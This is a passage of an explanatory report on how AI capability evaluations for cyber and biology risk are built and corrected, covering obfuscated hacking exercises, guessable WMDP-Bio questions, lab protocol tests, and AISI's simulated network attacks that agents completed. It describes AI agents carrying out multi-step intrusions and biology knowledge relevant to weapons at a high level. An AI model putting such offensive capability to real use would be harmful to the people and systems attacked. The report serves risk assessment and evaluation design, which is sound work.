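About 85% of the failures came from the 12 obfuscated versions, so the 97.9% figure mostly describes those. The limit must still have caused most failures on the two versions with all four additions, one with new names and one without. Even if every failure in the experiment with another cause had occurred on those two versions, the limit would have caused about 73% of their failures.

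However, reaching the limit is compatible with either explanation, because a model can run out of tokens when it is close to a solution or when it keeps trying without a workable approach.

The way the models handled the extra code suggests that many of them had the skill. They used about 4.3 tool commands per run on the original exercises and 8.4 on those with all four additions. Much of the increase came from commands that search a file for particular words or display a few chosen lines. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, solved one cluttered exercise by searching for the relevant functions and reading the lines around them, much as a security analyst would with a long, messy program.

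Two runs by DeepSeek V3.2 on an obfuscated exercise show how a failure can depend on luck. In both, the model quickly recognised how the obfuscator had packed the code and wrote a script to unpack it. One script worked, and the model then solved the exercise with little trouble. The other contained a typing error, and the model tried several useless approaches before it wrote a correct script. It then had too few tokens left to finish, but an actor who saw this failure could start again.

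Other evidence suggests a real limit on the models' skill. The budget was already much larger than they typically needed for the original exercises. On some obfuscated versions, all 65 runs failed (five for each of 13 configurations). Luck is unlikely to explain those failures, although a budget that was far too small still could.

The high reasoning setting made little difference overall. Honarvar and colleagues measured how often each configuration outperformed the others, counting a tie as half a win. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's figure from 46% to 52% and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60% to 56%. These results are not a good test of the budget explanation, because longer reasoning leaves fewer tokens for tool use.

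The best way to test whether the 200,000-token limit hid some of the models' skill would be to continue the failed runs with two and four times as many tokens. A steady rise in success would show that it did. If success stayed near 28% on the obfuscated exercises, the models probably lacked something that more computation cannot supply. Evaluators should also restart some failed runs, since a model that has taken a wrong approach may need fewer tokens to succeed from a fresh start than from a longer run. Honarvar and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might turn some failures into successes, but they did not run this experiment because of its cost.

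For now, the 64% is best understood as the success rate on cluttered code with a fixed and fairly low budget of 200,000 tokens. A criminal group or a state has no reason to stop there. The obfuscated score matters only when the target's code is hard to read. An attacker looking for flaws in open-source software can read the code as its programmers wrote it.

### The choice of exercises, and memory

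Honarvar and colleagues chose exercises that leading models could already solve, because making an exercise harder would have taught them nothing if the models already failed it. They first tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on 38 exercises that have Python solutions. The models reliably solved 21 and almost never solved the other 17. The researchers then dropped five of the 21 for technical reasons, such as faulty solutions.

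The 98.0% clean score therefore results from the selection and does not measure how good the models are at hacking. Choosing only solved tasks can also create a false drop, because some of the successes may have been lucky and will not recur. None of the models used for the selection took part in the main experiment, and success on the original exercises was still 98.0%, so that did not happen here.

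The selection limits how the results can be used. The models were more capable than these exercises required, so losses on harder ones could be larger than those in the table. Only two of the 16 exercises came from Cybench, the collection whose exercises the models mostly failed, and the experiment does not justify cutting a model's score on the whole of Cybench by 35%.

The obfuscation test also gives some information about memorised answers. Obfuscation does not change what a program does, so a model that remembered an exercise's flag could have submitted it for any version, however unreadable the code. The models solved only about 12% of the obfuscated exercises that required them to understand a program, so they evidently could not rely on remembered flags. They may still have remembered general methods from published solutions, which would also work on every version.

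OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model of that name in September 2026, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model's exposure to older flaws might have affected its results, OpenAI also built a version of the test from flaws dated June to August 2026. A lower score on the new set would point to contamination only if the recent flaws are no harder to exploit than the older ones.

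### Biology questions that models answered unseen

WMDP-Bio is a public test of biological knowledge that could be relevant to weapons. It has 1,273 questions with four answer options each, so random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 25%. The questions are harmless in themselves and serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, needed such a test to find out whether a model stays ignorant of a subject if its developers remove the relevant documents from its training data. They suspected that models could score well on WMDP-Bio by exploiting the answer options, since always picking the longest one gives 46%. They therefore looked for the questions most open to guessing:

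1. They removed every question and kept only its four answer options.
2. They asked three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B, to pick the right option.
3. They marked a question as guessable if all three models picked correctly.

The three models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, about twice what chance would give. All three answered correctly on 405 questions, or 32% of the test. Three random guessers would do so on only about 20 questions, and three models with these accuracies on only about 179 if their successes were unrelated, so the same options must have revealed the answer to all three.

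Contamination is an unlikely explanation for at least one of them, because Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP-Bio appeared in March 2024.

O'Brien and colleagues then compared scores on the 405 guessable questions with scores on the remaining 868. They tested three models of their own, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained one on all the data and the other two on data that excluded most documents related to biological threats.

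| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable | Other 868 | Drop from all to 868 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 9.6 points |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 7.3 points |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 5.2 points |

### The size of the correction

Leaving out the guessable questions lowers the unfiltered model's score by 9.6 points, from 52.8% to 43.2%, a relative loss of 18%. The estimate of how much the model knows falls by more, because random guessing among four options would score 25% on average. If the model answers correctly whenever it knows the answer and otherwise guesses at random, the estimated share of answers it knows falls from 37% to 24%, a drop of about a third.

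This correction is justified because there is direct evidence of a shortcut. The three guessing models were not given the question, so their success did not show that they could answer it. In the obfuscated security exercises, researchers found that models failed under harder conditions, not that they succeeded without the relevant skill.

The 43.2% is still an estimate and may be too low. Data filtering lowered models' scores by 17 to 24 points on the guessable questions but only about 9 on the others. If the guessable questions had tested only the ability to spot a long answer, removing biology documents should have made little difference to those scores. Some of the answer options are probably statements that a person who knows biology can recognise as true or false without seeing the question. Dropping all 405 questions therefore removes some evidence of real knowledge along with the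 shortcuts.

The 43.2% figure may also be too high. Judging by their overall scores, the guessing models still chose correctly on 27% to 34% of the remaining 868 questions. The upper end is clearly above chance, so some of the options still contain clues, at least for Llama 3.3.

O'Brien and colleagues also used a second method, which prevents a model from comparing options. They gave the model each question with one possible answer at a time and measured the probability it assigned to each answer. They dropped 197 questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with "all of the above", which left 1,076. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Their scores of about 34% on the 868 multiple-choice questions may therefore come partly from comparing options.

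The filtered models might also have scored low because they were unused to multiple-choice tests, since the filter could have removed examples of them. To check, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the one with the weaker filter extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both gained only about two points on the 868 questions, and the filtered model remained well behind, so unfamiliarity with the format was not the main cause of its low score.

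The corrected score measures what a model knows without help. The filtered models did well on a separate set of biology questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A risk assessment that assumes an actor with access to scientific papers therefore cannot rely on the low score alone. O'Brien and colleagues also say that such an actor could search for the papers directly, so the model might not help much.

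### Published and unpublished laboratory protocols

To assess laboratory skills, evaluators can compare a test based on published material with one based on material that has never been online. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers one test of each kind. Both tests describe a laboratory protocol (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment) that contains a mistake, along with the poor result that followed. The model has to explain in its own words how to correct the mistake.

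| | ProtocolQA Open-Ended | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 108, adapted from a multiple-choice test | 156, three for each of 52 protocols |
| Source of the protocols | Common published procedures | Procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not online |
| Mistakes | Egregious | Subtle or realistic |
| Human test-takers | 19 scientists with PhDs | 12 experts with PhDs |
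| Human scores | Median 42%, consensus 54% | 80th percentile 36.4% |

OpenAI added an uncontaminated test of this skill after outside reviewers asked for changes to its assessment of gpt-oss. Experts who based a protocol on a publication had to alter at least several steps significantly. Independent experts then reviewed the questions.

In the August 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 scored highest on both tests, and every model scored below the human baselines. The other models included gpt-oss with extra training in biology and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Wallace and colleagues had trained gpt-oss to find errors that o3 had inserted into protocols from the internet, a task much like ProtocolQA.

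These results are now a poor guide to the best systems. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in that family as having High capability in biology, the level at which it expects a model to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It treated o3 as below that level.

The difference between a model's two scores can't be attributed to familiarity alone, because the two tests also differ in their protocols, the subtlety of the mistakes and the people who wrote the questions. A model could do worse on TroubleshootingBench just because the mistakes there are subtler and so harder to find.

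The human scores support this. An expert at the 80th percentile scored only 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, while the median expert scored 42% on ProtocolQA. Different experts took the two tests, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the groups. The experts may also have known some of the common procedures in ProtocolQA, in which case familiarity helped people as well as models.

Another test in the same assessment used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote and never published. Every model scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for experts with PhDs, though none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Since the models did well on these unpublished questions, novelty alone does not explain their weaker results on TroubleshootingBench. Having to produce an answer instead of choosing one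 may matter as much.

A matched comparison would test people and a model on two versions of the same protocols. Experts would write altered versions of published procedures, keeping the difficulty similar, and insert the same kinds of mistake into both versions. Each person would take both tests but see only one version of any protocol. Suppose people score 42% on the published versions and 36% on the altered ones, while a model scores 40% and 25%. The model's score drops 15 points and the people's drops 6, so about 9 points of the model's drop would need an explanation other than general difficulty. A plausible one would be that the model had memorised the published procedures.

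### Memorised answers in biological design

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on designing something new rather than answering questions about biology. In each of 30 tasks, the model proposed small changes to a protein. The researchers compared each proposal with measurements that other scientists had already published, and made nothing in a laboratory themselves. On their scale, 0 is the average measured change and 1 is one standard deviation above it in the harmful direction. Without tools, the models averaged 0.36.

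A model could get a high score by repeating well-known changes from the scientific literature. Wang and colleagues had no direct way to identify memorised answers, so they used agreement between models as a sign of memorisation. If most models propose the same change, it is probably well known. They found such agreement in 16 of the 30 tasks.

| Comparison in those 16 tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score of changes that most models proposed | 0.67 |
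| Average score of changes that only one or two models proposed | 0.38 |
| Tasks in which the best proposal was not a common one | 12 of 16 |
| Final answers made up mostly of common changes, after using tools | 0.57 |
| Final answers made up mostly of individual changes, after using tools | 0.60 |

Models copy known changes, and those changes are more harmful on average. But Wang and colleagues conclude that copying does not explain high scores, because models that used tools did just as well with their own proposals. In one task, the two most popular changes scored −0.78 and 0.22, while a change that only one model proposed scored 2.30.

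The best proposal was usually an uncommon one, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because uncommon proposals probably far outnumber common ones. If a task had 20 proposals of equal average quality and two were common, the best would be uncommon 90% of the time. The similar scores of 0.57 and 0.60 are more informative because they do not depend on picking the best from groups of different sizes.

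Agreement is also an imperfect sign of memory. Models may agree because they reason in similar ways, and a model that proposes something unusual may have remembered an obscure paper. The laboratory measurements were already public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, though they could not look them up during the test. New measurements would settle the question, but Wang and colleagues argue that producing them for dangerous designs would create the hazard that the test is meant to monitor. Evaluators could perhaps repeat the check on harmless proteins, since a laboratory can safely measure new changes to them.

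The test also checked the effect of wording by presenting each task in three versions that differed only in their headings, such as "Task" and "Your task is as follows". A program confirmed this for all 1,350 prompts. The edits never exceeded 1% of a prompt's length, so the check guards against results that depend on a particular heading but cannot show how the models would handle the varied ways people describe a problem.

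Scores changed more informatively when the models had specialised biology software and up to four rounds of revision, with the average rising from 0.36 to 0.48. Models with adjustable reasoning ran at a low setting, so better elicitation might have raised the average further.

In one task, readings from one software tool were almost exactly opposite to the laboratory results. Of the 11 models that attempted this task, four submitted worse designs after using the tools, and the largest drop was 0.21. Most of the others improved, one by more than a standard deviation. Nobody had planted the misleading readings as a test, and the relevance of tools also varies from task to task in real research. An evaluator could learn more about how a model handles bad evidence from such a case than from a change of headings, but one task is too few for a general estimate.

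### Changes these results would justify in a risk score

| Result | Change to the capability score | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Security exercises with new names | None | – |
| Security exercises with four additions, or obfuscated | None for readable code; a separate, lower score for cluttered or obfuscated code | Runs with larger budgets, and harder exercises |
| Guessable questions in WMDP-Bio | Replace the full score with the score on the 868 questions, 9.6 points lower for the unfiltered model | The same comparison for each new model |
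| ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench | None from the difference between them; compare each score with its own human baseline | Matched versions of the same protocols |
| Memory check in DRYLAB-Bench | None | Measurements that models cannot have seen |

Only the biology questions support correcting a model's score by subtracting points, but the 9.6-point loss was measured on one small model. The two filtered models lost 7.3 and 5.2 points on the same questions. A much stronger model might know nearly all the answers and lose almost no points, so evaluators should score every model on the 868 questions instead of subtracting a standard amount.

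The threshold has to change along with the score. Suppose evaluators investigate further whenever a model scores at least 50% on WMDP-Bio. The unfiltered model would exceed that threshold on the full test but fall below it on the 868 questions. But if the 50% came from people who took the full test, some of them probably noticed the long answers too, so evaluators would first have to recalculate the human score on those 868 questions.

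## Whether robustness carries over from one setting to another

A model's drop in performance on altered puzzles can help predict how well it will do on hazardous tasks only if robustness is a fairly general trait, so that models that cope well with changes in one setting tend to cope well in others. If the drop instead depends on the particular task and the particular change, a puzzle result describes little beyond the puzzle. Researchers can tell which is closer to the truth by testing the same models in several settings and comparing which models' performance drops most in each.

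### Ten agents on two kinds of office work

Xu and colleagues ran ten models as agents on 25 professional tasks from APEX-Agents and 25 software jobs from Toolathlon. They altered the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions by removing needed information, adding irrelevant material or inserting something false, which makes 12 kinds of disturbance. Each model did every task once undisturbed and once with each disturbance, so its clean score on a benchmark comes from 25 runs and its perturbed score from 300.

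Every model's score fell on both benchmarks. The average fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents and by 26.4% on Toolathlon. This table lists the models by their loss on APEX-Agents, with their rank in brackets. The capability index combines many public benchmarks.

| Model | Capability index | Relative loss, APEX-Agents | Relative loss, Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 2.5% (1) | 28.1% (6) |
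| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 4.4% (2) | 24.7% (5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 5.7% (3) | 12.6% (2) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 14.1% (4) | 31.7% (7) |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 15.5% (5) | 48.1% (9) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 15.8% (6) | 11.6% (1) |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 27.4% (7) | 55.6% (10) |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 40.5% (8) | 22.1% (3) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 43.1% (9) | 40.8% (8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 46.6% (10) | 23.6% (4) |

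The two DeepSeek models differ by one point on the capability index. V4-Flash lost more than ten times as large a share of its score as V4-Pro on APEX-Agents, but the two lost almost the same share on Toolathlon. An evaluator who had seen only the APEX-Agents results would have called V4-Pro robust and V4-Flash brittle, and would have been wrong to expect that difference on Toolathlon.

A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the models. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The two columns of losses have a rank correlation of about 0.05, and Xu and colleagues describe the rankings as almost independent.

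General capability did not predict robustness well either. More capable models tended to lose less, but the rank correlations were only about 0.30 on APEX-Agents and 0.36 on Toolathlon, and with ten models a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. The three models with the highest index did lose less than half as much as the others on average, though some of that may be because strong models have ability to spare when a task gets harder. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should measure robustness in the environment where they plan to use a model, rather than infer it from general capability.

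### How far chance could explain the rankings

A sample of ten models is too small to show that robustness does not carry over. The correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.7, which is consistent with a fairly strong general trait.

The individual ranks are also unreliable. On Toolathlon, one fewer clean success would have moved DeepSeek-V4-Pro from fifth place to third, and one more would have moved it to seventh. Kimi-K3's first place on APEX-Agents is based on a clean score of 40 and a perturbed score of 39, a loss of 2.5%. If bad luck lowered its clean score by 10 points, its true loss is 22%.

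Noise of this kind pushes correlations towards zero. Classical test theory has a formula for the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(repeatability of test A × repeatability of test B)

Repeatability means the correlation between two runs of the same test on the same models. If the true correlation between two tests is 0.8 and each test has a repeatability of 0.5, researchers will see a correlation of about 0.4. Xu and colleagues ran each version of each task once, so they could not measure repeatability by comparing repeated runs.

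In the table, V4-Flash fell from 88 to 47 on APEX-Agents, far too large a drop to be due to chance, but it had no comparable drop on Toolathlon. This case is stronger evidence than the overall correlation that a large loss in one setting need not appear in another.

The choice of tasks is another reason for doubt. Toolathlon has 79 tasks, but the comparison includes only the 25 for which all the runs finished within the computing budget. The missing tasks may well include the longest ones, where a small disturbance has the most time to cause problems.

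### Why a gap in the instructions differs from a rewording

Rewording a task leaves the agent with all the information it needs, whereas missing or false information also tests whether the agent catches errors. A model may handle one kind of change well and the other poorly.

In the acquisition task in AgentPerturb, the agent had to subtract the price multiple of the purchased company (4.5) from that of the buyer (17.1) and multiply the result by earnings of $466 million, which gives $5,871.6 million. Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from the agent's notes, although the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million. It had solved the undisturbed version, so it could do the calculation, but it did not check whether its notes were complete.

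Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which V4-Flash failed a disturbed task after succeeding on the clean one. In 27 of them, the model's written reasoning contained no sign of doubt about any value or conclusion. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and use it in later steps.

False information also varies widely in degree. The instructions for generating it allowed a misspelled tool name, which is close to a rewording, but Xu and colleagues also describe a case where the notes directed the agent to the wrong document. In tests of Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5. This is probably because a missing tool is easy to notice, whereas a tool with a false description still runs and produces no error message. The groups were small (19 tasks each) and contained different tasks,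 so the comparison is only suggestive.

The most damaging changes also differed between the two benchmarks. In the five models with detailed results, removing information from the user's request did by far the most damage on Toolathlon. On APEX-Agents, several changes to the procedure and several kinds of irrelevant material did similar damage. Even if both tests were perfectly precise, a model that handles clutter well but rarely asks questions would rank high on APEX-Agents and low on Toolathlon.

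Xu and colleagues found that when one kind of disturbance hurt a model on a task, other kinds tended to hurt it on the same task, with average rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.45. This shows that certain tasks are fragile, but not whether certain models are generally robust, because the calculation removes overall differences between models.

A risk assessment depends heavily on who is using the agent, because a skilled attacker can supply some of the missing facts or spot an absurd result, while a novice may be unable to do either.

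### Paraphrases, faulty tools and repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues made milder changes. They tested their 15 models on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves the customers of a simulated airline. They made three kinds of change:

- **Paraphrases:** five versions of each instruction, written by GPT-4o in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
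- **Tool faults:** timeouts, server errors and garbled responses.
- **Changed formats:** renamed data fields, and dates or times written in another style.

Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or formats changed. The models differed much more in how well they handled paraphrases, although the newest ones generally did somewhat better than their predecessors.

A near-perfect score on the faulty-tool test is weak evidence of how well an agent copes when a tool keeps failing. The test software disrupted a fifth of all tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent gets an actual error in about 2% of calls.

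Robustness rose noticeably with newer models on GAIA but only marginally on τ-bench. Within GAIA, it had no systematic relationship with question difficulty.

Rabanser and colleagues cap their robustness ratio at 1, which makes such comparisons harder because random variation can lower a capped score but can't raise it above 1. Suppose a model solves 13 of 26 tasks in the original version, 15 in one altered version and 11 in another. The ratios are 1.15 and 0.85, which average 1, so the changes made no difference overall. After capping, the average is 0.92, and the model appears slightly brittle.

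The cap also erases differences among the highest-scoring models, since a model that improves by 20% after a change and one that stays the same both receive a 1. If many models share that score, their ranking on the benchmark is of little use for comparison with their ranking on another. Researchers who want to know whether robustness is general should therefore publish the uncapped ratios.

Consistency is measured separately from robustness. Rabanser and colleagues gave each agent the same unchanged task five times and recorded how often the outcome differed. Consistency was low across all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, whereas robustness generally improved with size. The headline finding of slow progress in reliability refers to an average of consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failure, so it does not show that robustness has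 stagnated.

However, an inconsistent agent can look brittle when researchers run each version of a task only once. An agent that solves a task 60% of the time, whatever the wording, will succeed on the clean version and fail on the altered one in 24% of pairs (0.6 × 0.4), so some of V4-Flash's 30 failures may not have been caused by the disturbance.

### From one kind of change to another

Robustness might fail to carry over even on a single set of questions if models react differently to different changes. Romanou and colleagues measured losses by type of alteration on six multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the average drops for four of their eight models, in percentage points, with the most damaging alteration of each type on each benchmark:

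| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Padding with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Of the eight models, GPT-5 lost the least from padding and the most from paraphrases. Llama 3.1-8B lost over 21 points from padding, the largest average loss in the experiment, and nothing from paraphrases. Across the eight models, the rank correlations between pairs of alteration types range from about −0.5 to 0.4. None is statistically significant with so few models, but they don't support the idea that robustness is a single trait.

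A model that copes with single changes may not cope with several together. When Romanou and colleagues applied two alterations in succession to questions for Qwen3-8B, some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either alteration did alone. The order of the alterations also affected the result. Similarly, in Honarvar and colleagues' security exercises, combined changes caused a loss twice the sum of the separate losses.

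Romanou and colleagues also report that a single alteration changed the relative ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure includes small changes, such as a single swap between neighbouring models, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new orders. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the order more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67. These figures describe how the models rank by score, not which model's score falls least. They suggest that the original order usually survives largely intact, as it did in the planning experiments of Corrêa and colleagues.

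Most such experiments apply each change at one strength. Golsefid instead altered 100 school mathematics problems at five levels of severity and recorded the first level at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its own clean score:

| Type of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording or new layout | None | None | None | None |
| Typing errors and other noise | None | None | None | Level 2 |
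| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | Level 1 | None |
| Extra material on the topic | None | None | Level 3 | None |
| Conflicting instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 5 |

GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini have nearly opposite weaknesses. Irrelevant sentences and extra material made GPT-4o mini fail but barely affected Phi-4-mini, while the reverse was true of typing errors. Phi-4-mini solved 72% of the unaltered problems, by far the lowest score of the four models, so its tolerance of irrelevant material does not come from greater ability.

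The levels are not comparable between rows, because Golsefid defined them separately for each type of change. For unanswerable questions, the levels are five different kinds of question, from missing information at level 1 to an impossible premise at level 5. Average accuracy across all the tests falls steeply at level 5, mostly because of the impossible premises, so the fall is weak evidence that models break down once a disturbance becomes severe enough. Three of the models flagged only 7% to 8% of the impossible premises, while Phi-4-mini flagged 47%.

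All four models are small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026. The two strongest already withstood every change that preserved the problem's meaning, except severe conflicting instructions. School mathematics is therefore too easy to reveal differences in robustness between today's leading models, so it can't support predictions based on those differences.

### Measuring whether puzzle results predict anything

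None of these four studies compared models' robustness on puzzles with their later performance on realistic or hazardous work, so none tests the prediction directly. Engineers in other fields would not assume it holds. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, accept a reliability claim only for the exact configuration tested and under stated operating conditions.

The AgentPerturb scores allow a small rehearsal of a direct test. An evaluator who wants to predict which models do best on undisturbed Toolathlon tasks can use either their clean or their perturbed scores on APEX-Agents. The clean scores have a rank correlation of about 0.42 with the outcome, and the perturbed scores about 0.58. At first sight the perturbed scores predict better. But with ten models the difference could easily be chance, and the perturbed scores rest on 12 times as many runs, which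 makes them more precise whatever the disturbances measure. A proper study would have to remove both problems:

1. Choose at least 30 models from many developers, and give all of them the same tools and computing budget.
2. Test them on puzzles in original and altered versions of equal difficulty, with the same number of runs for each version.
3. Record the predictions, then test the same models on new tasks that nobody has published. These could include break-ins on a closed simulated network and harmless laboratory procedures that go wrong.
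4. Predict the results from the clean scores alone, then from the clean and perturbed scores together, and compare the errors on models that played no part in fitting the predictions.

Each model is a single data point, so the number of models limits which correlations researchers can detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, they need about 29 models, and for a correlation of 0.3 they need about 85. With ten models, they can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.8 or higher. Versions of the same model tend to resemble each other, so adding several from one developer helps less than adding the same number of unrelated models.

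The second step requires equal difficulty, which researchers can check by testing people or, for planning puzzles, conventional planning programs. They can also repeat both versions to find out how much of a weak correlation is due to noise. The changes should include missing and false information as well as new names, since the results so far suggest that tolerance of one kind of change is a weak predictor of tolerance of another.

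The comparison with clean scores is the most important part of the design. Capable models tend to do better on everything, so puzzle robustness may correlate with hazardous performance without adding any information beyond clean scores. Suppose clean scores correlate 0.8 with the outcome and 0.7 with robustness. Robustness will then correlate 0.56 with the outcome (0.8 × 0.7) even if the two are unrelated once clean scores are held fixed. A study that reported only the 0.56 would seem to confirm the prediction.

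Evaluators usually have scores on unaltered cybersecurity or biology tests as well as on unaltered puzzles, and the cybersecurity and biology scores are the harder baseline to beat. Altered puzzles are worth running for this purpose only if they improve a forecast that already uses those scores. The study should also record success on a single attempt and over ten attempts, since robustness might predict the first but not the second.

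A set of thirty models will include old ones, and a relationship found among old models may not hold for new ones. Evaluators need forecasts for models that do not yet exist, so the best models to leave out of the fitting are the most recent.

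## Results on new attacks, laboratory work and real systems

No study has yet shown whether robustness on puzzles predicts hazardous performance. But in some results from 2025 and 2026, AI agents attacked simulated company networks, novices attempted laboratory work with an AI model's help, and agents acted on real computer systems. These tasks are much closer to the harms than any puzzle is, and each result can be compared with what an evaluator who relied on brittleness would have expected.

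### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four separate sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. An agent must use what it finds at each step to reach the next, whereas a capture-the-flag exercise tests one skill at a time.

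In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18, more than half of the attack. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over all its runs.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the attack, in 2 of 10 runs according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10 and reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six, so the two versions of Mythos Preview may be equally capable of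 this attack. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 runs.

The earlier version failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily show weakness in attacking industrial equipment, so it is easy to read too much into the low score.

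An evaluator's prediction from puzzle results would have depended on which model was tested. GPT-4.1's complete failure on disguised planning tasks would have suggested that an agent would soon fail in an unfamiliar network, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss would have given little reason to discount the agent's expected performance there.

Small reductions in the success rate per step compound over an attack this long. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, completing the attack in 30% of runs would require a success rate of about 96% on each step. Lowering that rate by a tenth to account for brittleness would reduce the forecast to about 1%. Real steps vary in difficulty and often allow retries, but the example shows how risky it is to apply a reduction taken from another test.

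The token limit also strongly affects results. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run, 500 times the limit in Honarvar and colleagues' altered security exercises, and performance was still improving at that point. In a separate set of short hacking tasks, AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. It also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit, so its earlier failures on that task came from having too few tokens rather than from lacking the skill.

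### From a weak network to a hardened one

The Last Ones is much easier to attack than a well-defended company. The agent starts with access to the network, where AISI has deliberately placed weaknesses. Nobody monitors the network, there are no defensive tools, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to them.

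AISI then built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

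| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | A well-defended company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately planted route | Yes | No | No |
| Automated defences | None | Yes | Yes |
| People who respond to an attack | None | None | Yes |
| Attacker's starting point | Inside the network | Further inside than AISI intended, but without login details | Usually outside |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, but its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

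Zero Energy is probably the best available evidence against the suspicion that AI models pass hacking tests by remembering them. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. They could not have read a solution, because AISI had not designed one. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the agents formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. The agents surely used general knowledge from their training, as a human expert would.

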